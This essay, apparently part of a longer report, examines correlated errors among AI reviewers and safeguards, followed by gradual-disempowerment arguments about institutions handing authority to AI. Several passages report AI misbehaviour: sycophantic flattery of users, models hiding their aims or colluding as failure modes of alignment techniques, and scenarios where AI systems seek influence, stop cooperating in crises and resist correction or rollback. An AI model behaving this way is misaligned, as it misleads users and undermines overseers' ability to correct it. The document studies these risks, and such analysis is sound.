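OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic in the company's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined 56 long conversations and also found that, in the ordinary chat window, GPT-5 flattered users and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did. The results were very different when the researchers used the same models through the programming interface that most automated tests use, so such tests may misjudge what users experience.

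Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which are roughly the opposite fault.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from several companies, including the leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend in this imbalance since 2024. Users therefore could not have reliably avoided flattery by switching to a rival's chatbot.

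Some of the apparent progress may also depend on how a test words its questions. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about choices with no correct answer, such as a name for a cat. When the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", many newer models agreed less often than when the user asked neutrally whether Luna was the better choice. A test that used only the "right?" wording would suggest that developers had fixed the problem. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 percentage points on average. Agreeing about a cat's name is harmless, so these results are weak evidence of how often the models give bad advice. They do show that developers can remove one form of sycophancy and leave another in place, and that a fixed test may stop measuring the fault once developers have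 trained against it.

### How many decisions changed

Nobody knows how many decisions the April update altered. OpenAI has not said how many people asked for advice in those days, and it cannot see what most of them did next. Estimates vary widely with the assumptions. If 1% of 500 million users asked about an important decision, and flattery changed the choice of 1% of those, the update altered 50,000 decisions. If both shares were 0.1%, it altered 500, and if both were 10%, five million. Some of those changes may have been for the better, since some people need encouragement to carry out a good plan.

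The cause is uncertain too. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes the weights of the reward signals or the results of removing one change at a time. The experiments can't supply the missing evidence, because most of them used written instructions to produce flattery, and the April version may have been more or less persuasive than the versions tested. The best evidence is probably in OpenAI's A/B test, which gave some users the new version while others kept the old one. Comparing what the two groups later told ChatGPT about their decisions might give a rough estimate of the harm, but neither account mentions such a comparison.

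## Adding a second decision-maker: when do errors cancel?

OpenAI released its April 2025 update because users in a trial favoured it, although some expert testers had doubts. Requiring both checks to approve an update would have held this one back, but it would also hold back some good updates. The value of a second check depends on how often each check is wrong, in which direction, and how often both are wrong about the same case.

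### Two approvals or either one

Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares two ways of combining the judgements of people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone along the chain approves it, while in a polyarchy one person's approval is enough. A planning ministry resembles a hierarchy because a project it rejects can't be taken elsewhere, whereas in a market an inventor can take a rejected idea to another firm.

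Take two reviewers who each wrongly accept a share p of bad cases and wrongly reject the same share of good ones, and write r for the correlation between their errors. Then

chance that both are wrong = p² + r p(1 − p)

chance that at least one is wrong = 2p − p² − r p(1 − p)

If both reviewers must approve, a bad case gets through only when both are wrong, but a good case is rejected when either is wrong. If one approval is enough, the formulas for these two errors swap. The table uses p = 10%.

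| Rule | Bad cases accepted, r = 0 | Bad cases accepted, r = 0.5 | Good cases rejected, r = 0 | Good cases rejected, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 5.5% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Either may approve | 19% | 14.5% | 1% | 5.5% |

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications and should refuse 200 of them. Requiring two independent approvals instead of one stops another 18 bad applications but turns away another 72 good ones. If the reviewers' errors are correlated at r = 0.5, it stops another nine and turns away another 36. Either way, the office loses four good applications for every extra bad one it stops, so double approval makes sense only if accepting a bad application does more than four times as much harm as refusing a good one. If it does less harm than that, it is better to accept any application that either reviewer approves.

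In this example, correlation doesn't affect which rule is right, because the error rates and correlations are the same for good and bad cases. It does reduce the benefit of adding a second reviewer. At r = 0.5 the benefit is half what it would be with independent errors, and at r = 1 it is zero.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Reviewers can make correlated errors without ever communicating. Suppose 18.2% of bad cases are hard to recognise, and each reviewer independently misses 55% of those and none of the other bad cases. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all bad cases (0.182 × 0.55), and both miss 5.5% (0.182 × 0.55²), the same result as for r = 0.5.

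Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the programs' results determines the output. Its supporters assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

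Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Recruiting students from two universities did not prevent shared faults, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both. The students tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson said that voting might still be useful, but less reliable than the theory predicted.

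They also describe systems that treat disagreement between programs as a sign of error instead of taking a vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much, because the crew can fly and land without it. A Swedish railway system turns its signals red when its programs disagree. This arrangement needs a safe fallback, and it can't detect an error when both programs make the same mistake.

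Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

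Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. One program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, while the other 47 averaged only about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. About a third of the groups still failed on some inputs. Those groups averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. Such similar counts suggest that in nearly all these groups, two members shared the same fault and outvoted the third.

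### Language models with the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also tend to pick those.

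Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. This may be because more accurate models make fewer random mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong are the ones that mislead every model.

This affects companies that use one model to grade another. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and marks a correct answer as wrong if it does not know the answer. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. A developer who uses last year's model to grade this year's could therefore miss improvements as well as shared faults.

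They also simulated a job market using 20 models' ratings of real résumés. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the 20% may have suited none of the jobs. The firms hired the best people when each used the latest model from one of five companies, even though those models agreed with each other more than a random selection did.

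Later studies found similar patterns in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

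*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. It uses the formula that reduced a million correlated decisions to about a hundred independent ones, in which k judges with average error correlation r are worth k / [1 + (k − 1) r] votes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. When all nine models agreed, their answer still differed from that of the majority of 100 people 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people were divided, so unanimous answers would probably be wrong less often on clearer questions.

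### When every model fails

The correlation between pairs of reviewers' errors doesn't determine how often a large group fails together. The table compares the reviewers from the earlier example with a group that faces a few impossible cases. In both groups, each reviewer misses 10% of bad cases, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.5.

| | Share of bad cases that are hard | What each reviewer misses | Both of two reviewers miss | All of ten reviewers miss |
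|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases | 18.2% | 55% of hard cases, no others | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| Impossible cases | 5.3% | All hard cases, 5% of others | 5.5% | 5.3% |

Adding reviewers nearly solves the problem in the first row but does not help with the impossible cases in the second. An organisation that had tested only pairs of reviewers could not tell which situation it was in.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that language models are closer to the second row than their pairwise correlations imply. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. No vote among these models, and no program that chooses which model to ask, could have been right more than 94.8% of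 the time. Seventeen problems are a small sample, and some of the shared failures could be mistakes in the answer key. Newer models may solve some of these problems. A company can run the same test on any group of models before paying for all of them.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A system can also check itself by answering the same question several times. Whether this works depends on whether its errors change from one run to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

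error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. Suppose a model estimates a bill that is really £100, and its answers average £90 with a standard deviation of £20. The average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500, of which variance contributes 400. Averaging 16 runs divides the variance by 16 and lowers the total to 100 + 25 = 125. More runs cannot lower it below 100, because the bias remains. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with a model called o4-mini on difficult science questions, where averaging reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs and left bias unchanged.

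Voting guards against random mistakes, but it can make a biased system more consistently wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of runs, the majority of 101 runs will be correct about 98% of the time. If it answers correctly in only 40% of runs, the majority will be correct about 2% of the time. In that case, voting gives almost every user who asks the question the same wrong answer, whereas two in five would have received a correct answer from a single run.

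Asking different models instead of repeating one reduces only the biases the models don't share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average, but different models tended to be wrong about the same items in the same direction. Averaging 15 models left the bias about as large as before, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four.

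Hägele and colleagues found that variance accounts for a growing share of the error as models reason for longer or take more actions. They call this share incoherence, and it rose on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Even on a single question, longer-than-usual attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate. Larger models in one family were more coherent on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

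This suggests that failures on long tasks will be less concentrated than failures on short ones. If a thousand copies of a model each spend a day on the same kind of project, they will tend to go wrong at different points, more like a thousand employees than like Robodebt's averaging rule. A second attempt will also catch more of the errors than it would on a short task. Hägele and colleagues expect such failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

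There are three reasons not to rely on this. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise simply because bias has fallen. Repeating a task helps only if somebody can compare the attempts before any takes effect, and a payment or a prescription may be hard to undo. Most importantly, the tests had clear right answers, so no model was given a badly chosen objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate where the training objective is wrong. The health-risk algorithm had a wrong objective, and running it repeatedly would have given the same patients the same low scores.

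### Safeguards with the same weaknesses

AI developers increasingly use several safeguards at once, so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures always coincide.

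They then compared seven techniques for making AI systems do what people want, and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. Three train a model on judgements from people or other models. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) uses human ratings, RLAIF uses ratings from an AI, and weak-to-strong training has a less capable supervisor teach a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and directly changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. The table gives their verdicts on these five techniques.

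| Condition | RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept a costlier or weaker system | Works | Unclear | Works |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Can fail | Can fail | Works |
| Models learn early to hide their real aims | Can fail | Works | Can fail |
| AI systems collude | Can fail, except RLHF | Can fail | Works |
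| Training on one bad habit spreads to others | Can fail | Can fail | Works |
| Judging an answer is as hard as producing it | Can fail | Can fail | Works |
| Safety training carries over badly to new situations | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have nearly the same weaknesses, so using all three gives much less protection than three techniques with different weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering share fewer weaknesses, and only the last condition clearly defeats both. The remaining two techniques avoid more of the conditions, but they are so expensive or limiting that companies might not adopt them.

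These are two researchers' judgements, not experimental results, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. The table also can't be used to calculate how correlated the techniques' failures are, because two techniques that can both fail under some condition may still fail on different occasions, and nobody knows how likely each condition is. Nobody has shown that debate works in practice, or that developers can combine it with current training methods. The analysis is most useful for choosing what to test next.

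### Which differences between reviewers help

The easiest way to get a different reviewer is to buy a model from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps by having pairs of models judge true and false claims. If the reviewers have different error rates p₁ and p₂,

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

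The share of false claims that both reviewers accept can never exceed the error rate of the better reviewer. In one comparison, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A reviewer who differs more from the first may also be less accurate. Suppose the first reviewer errs in 10% of cases, and an organisation can add either a similar reviewer who errs in 5% (r = 0.5) or a very different one who errs in 30% (r = 0.1). If both reviewers must approve, 3.8% of bad cases get through with the similar reviewer and 4.4% with the different one. Wrongful rejections are also higher, at 11% of good cases with the similar reviewer and about 36% with the different one. This is probably why the firms in the hiring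 simulation did best with accurate models that tended to agree.

Using models with different training data and methods can help somewhat more than just using models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models that seemed to have been produced in different ways and compared them with equally capable groups. The varied groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine. The largest reduction, 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, came on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, where the varied groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. Leaving a question unanswered instead of getting it wrong is useful if a person can take over, as the A310's crew can from its computers.

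Training reviewers differently cannot correct a fault in the instructions they all receive. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialised grading models and general language models made correlated errors when they marked work against the same criteria. Possible causes include reading the criteria too literally and not knowing unstated conventions.

A second decision-maker with different information about the case helps most when the error comes from a missing fact. An officer with payslips could have caught Robodebt's false debts, even if less skilled at everything else, but a second model with the same records would have been no help. For the health-risk algorithm, blood tests were more useful than a rival company's prediction of cost.

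Information from inside a model may be less independent than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues compared models' written answers with simple detectors that read the models' internal activity. With the detectors, the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the detectors were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

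Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong once, and if both models do so, they share an error. The method misses every case where both models confidently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one.

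Reviewers with different information can still waste it if one simply follows the other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat this conformity as a separate danger from using similar models. An easy precaution is to have each reviewer give a verdict before seeing the other's. The rule for combining the verdicts also matters. In Austin, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove on because a remote employee gave it a wrong answer. Letting the car pass only if both the software and the employee judged it safe could have prevented this, but would also make more cars wait unnecessarily.

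Incentives matter when a reviewer could find the error but has no reason to look for it. Under Robodebt, a second official with the same savings target would probably have approved the same debts. Debate is meant to solve this problem by rewarding each system for exposing the other's mistakes. But a reviewer who is blamed only for accepting bad cases is safest rejecting nearly everything, and if both decision-makers must approve, almost every case will then be rejected. Reviewers therefore need to be held accountable for rejecting good cases as well as for accepting bad ones.

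## Giving AI authority over whole institutions

Robodebt's averaging ended after the Solicitor-General advised against it, Waymo's cars left California's freeways because the state ordered them off, and OpenAI withdrew its update after users complained. Each time, people outside the system could recognise the fault and act on it. Some AI safety researchers fear that courts, regulators, newspapers and companies could all leave their decisions to AI, and that nobody would then be able to recognise and correct such faults. If these institutions all relied on the same model, they would also tend to overlook the same faults.

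Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop training on human ratings, described how the world might reach that point in a 2019 essay, "What failure looks like". The argument, which others have since developed, has four steps:

1. Institutions hand more and more decisions to AI, because those that do so outcompete those that don't.
2. The AI systems pursue results that somebody can measure, and these gradually diverge from what people want.
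3. People lose the knowledge to recognise the problem and the power to correct it.
4. The loss becomes permanent.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its influence over its long-term future and any realistic way to regain it, which could happen while people remain alive and prosperous. They stress that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, and that evidence for one step towards it is not evidence for the rest.

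### A handover without a hostile AI

AI can become dangerous when people give it authority one decision at a time, usually for a good reason, even if every system works as its designers intended. In the better-known story about dangerous AI, a system hides its real aims until it is strong enough to seize power. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Systemic Risks* compares the gradual transfer of authority to the 2008 financial crisis, which arose from the combined decisions of many institutions rather than from any single bank.

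The second half of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that have learned to seek influence, although nobody intended this. They behave well while that is the best way to gain influence, then stop cooperating during a war or a cyberattack, when people can't manage without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control even if nothing like this happens. If they are right, a developer could prove that its model has no hidden aims and still contribute to that loss of control.

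### Why institutions would delegate

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the handover. Companies that insist on human supervision would be slower and more expensive than their rivals. States would worry about falling behind other states, and rulers would like officials who never take bribes, build a following or challenge an order.

How quickly firms that keep human review lose market share depends on how much the review slows their growth. Suppose two groups of firms start out the same size. One keeps human review and grows by 3% a year, while the other drops it and grows by 5%. The first group's share of the market falls from a half to a third in 36 years, which gives governments plenty of time to make human review compulsory. If the growth rates are instead 10% and 30%, the first group's share falls to 30% in five years and 16% in ten.

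However, dropping human review doesn't always save money. Australia dropped it for that reason and had to return the money it had collected. The argument holds only if AI decides better, or much more cheaply, without a person checking it. That is already true in chess and may become true of much office work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as passive. Past technological changes provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The Luddites are a weak example, since the looms spread anyway, but the screenwriters won limits on how studios may use AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it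 easier to organise.

Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. Some countries could then learn from others' mistakes. But a country that held back might fall behind militarily, and Kulveit and colleagues think fear of this gives states a particularly strong reason to adopt AI early.

### When the figures improve and life does not

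Christiano argued that machine learning, which tries many things and repeats what works, favours goals with quick, measurable results. In his example, a campaign can learn by trial and error which message will make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help to create the kind of society Bob wants, because that takes years to become clear and is hard to measure.

American police departments had this problem before AI. They use a system called CompStat to track crime and judge officers' performance, and it led to widespread under-reporting. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) cites rough figures from a podcast: in one year New York's reported crime fell 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. The officers knew the truth and could tell an interviewer. If AI systems recorded the crimes, set the police budget and summarised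 the statistics for ministers and newspapers, they might all use the same wrong number, with nobody able to contradict it.

People usually notice when a measure gives absurd results. In the early days of computing, the mathematician George Dantzig had a machine work out the best diet for him. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar and the second 200 stock cubes a day, so Dantzig went back to common sense. Computers have since spread to most kinds of work, and people still consider things they can't calculate. But mistakes in a national crime strategy are harder to recognise than mistakes in a diet like Dantzig's, and experts may argue about the strategy for years.

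More capable AI could also make this step less likely, because a model that understands what people mean may not need a crude measure. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. But developers still have to train and test for what people mean, and in April 2025 OpenAI let approval ratings outweigh its testers' doubts.

A measured goal can also improve on human judgement. In a comment on Clarke's article, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that people would, on reflection, prefer more crime with human prejudice to less crime with algorithmic bias.

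### Why institutions serve people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments look after their citizens only partly because of elections. Governments also need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the ministries, and a soldier or a clerk can refuse an order. A state that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less and tends to be less responsive to them. If AI systems produced most of the income, policed the streets and ran the ministries, every country might become like an oil state. People would still vote, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

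This argument assumes that governments stay responsive more because they need their citizens than because of law and habit. Norway has enormous oil revenue and is still a democracy, and many countries pay good pensions to people who no longer work. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs. These examples suggest that established institutions can survive for decades after citizens lose some of their economic leverage. Nobody knows whether those institutions would survive the replacement of human soldiers and officials.

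Institutions can keep each other in check, as when the state regulates companies and the press watches the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution's influence over others can also work against the public. Their example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape both laws and attitudes. Many governments did restrict smoking, so the checks worked, but very late.

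People may lose the knowledge they need to oversee an institution before they lose formal power over it. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says the most likely danger is a world in which very few humans understand the most important fields. But AI could also help people understand those fields. In some ways a model is easier to examine than an official, because an auditor can run the same case a thousand times and change one detail each time. Shah argues that AI systems are easier to interpret than the people they replace, but accepts that one system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution was.

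### Could people take the authority back?

Clarke gives five reasons why people might fail to reverse the handover:

- Whoever stops using AI first loses to competitors.
- The people who profit from it lobby against change.
- Good figures make it unclear whether anything is wrong.
- Society forgets how to manage without AI.
- The systems themselves resist correction, because it would lower their scores.

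Shah expects the last two to matter most. Forgetting is easier to reverse than it may seem. Suppose an agency with 1,000 case officers lets AI decide its cases and stops hiring, and 7% of the remaining officers leave each year. The agency needs 600 officers to work without the AI, but it would have 560 after eight years and 234 after 20. Even then, if every experienced officer can train one recruit a year, the agency would have about 940 officers within two years, and it could keep using the AI in the meantime. Dependence is more dangerous when the AI has to stop at once, for example after a cyberattack, and the service is a power grid or a hospital network that can't close for two years.

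The British colonisation of New Zealand is one of Clarke's historical parallels, and Shah thinks it is a close one. Māori tribes sold land for guns and tools. Each tribe had good reason to, since those without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. By 1872 they had substantial influence over the country's future, but they had also broken agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. The loss became permanent partly because the British used force, and the argument about gradual handover is meant to work without force.

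In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back: they would have no alternative, and the AI systems could stop them. Christiano has also written that AI systems seeking power are the main way in which the problem would become permanent. The last step, in which the problem becomes permanent, is therefore the hardest to defend if no AI resists. People could resist a rollback instead, for example in a government that controls the systems or in companies that profit from them.

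Even a permanent loss of human control might not make daily life worse. The outcomes Clarke considers range from slow extinction to a world better than today's, in which human values are one influence among several.

### Clashes between separate systems

If competition pushes institutions to delegate decisions to AI, an authority with power over all of them could remove much of that pressure. No firm would lose customers by keeping human review if every firm had to keep it. Such an authority might also prevent harm that no single owner can foresee.

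David Manheim's 2019 paper on Goodhart's law in systems with several agents describes two kinds of failure that need no bad intent. One is accidental steering, in which actions that are harmless separately do damage together. Suppose a fish stock collapses if the yearly catch exceeds 1,000 tonnes. Ten fleets each catch 80 tonnes a year, and each fleet's AI raises its catch by 5% a year. After five years the total is about 1,021 tonnes, although no fleet has seen anything wrong in its own waters.

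Similarly, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. If one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more, each round multiplies the price by about 1.24, and a $50 book passes $20 million after 61 rounds.

The other innocent failure Manheim describes is poor coordination, in which systems with compatible aims waste resources by competing. For example, scientists competing for grants spend time on applications that they could have spent on research.

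The paper also covers deliberate exploitation, in which one system may take advantage of gaps in another's model of the world, feed it false or selected data, or control the computers it runs on. Centralisation is less useful against these dangers because, although a single system has fewer rivals to deceive it, an attacker who takes it over controls every decision it makes.

An authority can prevent many clashes without making the decisions itself. A catch limit, for example, protects the fish but lets each fleet decide where and when to go out. The dangers Manheim describes therefore support common rules more than they support a common decision-maker. But rules can also concentrate power, and CeSIA warns that safety regulation could put data centres and computing power in the hands of a few companies or state bodies, which might then use AI to suppress dissent.

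### The case for plural systems

In the Harvard discussion paper *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to the goal of building autonomous AI that surpasses people. They argue that it centralises decisions almost by design, because a system looks more autonomous when fewer people take part in it. Their example is GPT-3, an early large language model. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in a single year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. Siddarth and colleagues calculate that this was roughly as much per person as at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975.

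The comparison is somewhat misleading because the ratio measures how much money each person controlled, which is a poor guide to how many other people had to accept the results. Gosplan's staff directed investment for a whole country, whereas OpenAI's staff developed one product that competitors could try to improve on.

Siddarth and colleagues want funders to support many approaches that help people work together, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project. Their claim that pursuing autonomous AI is unproductive has held up badly. By September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The same progress makes their worry about concentrated power more serious, because institutions will hand more decisions to AI that works well.

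Systems with many decision-makers also need some common authority. Thousands of people write Wikipedia, but they work on one text under shared rules, and administrators can block anyone who breaks them. This arrangement is much closer to the catch limit than to a thousand AI systems that each pursue their owner's goal.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly over these questions in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer. Mills relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell how common the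 view is at Anthropic.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a conference the same month, he called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

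Amodei replied on the day of the Axios article that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that does a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei considers such automation clearly desirable in many cases, but would slow or stop some of it to limit job losses or to prevent AI from developing more powerful AI too independently.

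Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The executives seem to disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject letting AI run society, while their companies build systems that take over more work from people. They are also competitors, so each has a commercial reason to sound like the safest choice.

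Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a single car, because the passenger chooses the destination and the state can withdraw the permit. It is less clear for a system that completes the same task millions of times. Deciding whether one patient may have an operation is a task, but whoever sets the standard for every such decision is making policy. Robodebt's computer only did a calculation, but in practice that calculation replaced the fortnightly income test Parliament had written into law. A better way to tell whether an AI governs is to ask who sets the standard it applies and whether they can still change it.

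### What governments have handed over

Albania has gone furthest in giving AI a formal role. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a minister responsible for public procurement. On 17 November 2026 the public broadcaster reported that "Minister Diella" had presented a new system of centralised purchasing (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). According to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama*, Rama said that everything goes through Diella.

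The government describes a smaller role for AI. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that technology would support every stage of procurement but that people would still make the decisions. In the agency's undated announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the following autumn, so it was not yet part of the process then. None of these accounts mentions a contract that Diella awarded, and Diella appears to have much less power than its title suggests.

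In contrast to appointing an AI minister, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it does not use AI to make decisions affecting people or organisations without human oversight, in a statement reproduced in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. This commitment is sensible, but "oversight" could mean either that an officer studies each case or that an officer approves a list of a thousand cases.

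Governments have delegated more authority to systems without official titles than to those with them. Michigan used one such system, MiDAS, to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud while no official actively supervised it. The number of recommendations that officials change is a better guide to who decides than any title or promise. If officials approve 10,000 in a row, either the system is extremely accurate or they have stopped judging the cases themselves, and somebody has to recheck a sample to find out which.

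## Testing, appeals and staged release

Rechecking a sample of decisions can reveal a system's mistakes, but usually after people have suffered from them. An organisation can limit the harm earlier by releasing the system in stages. The organisation can also find mistakes that its own records would never show by accepting some cases the system would reject and by letting people appeal. Where candidates are nearly equal, it can draw lots so that the same people don't lose every time.

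### Staged release

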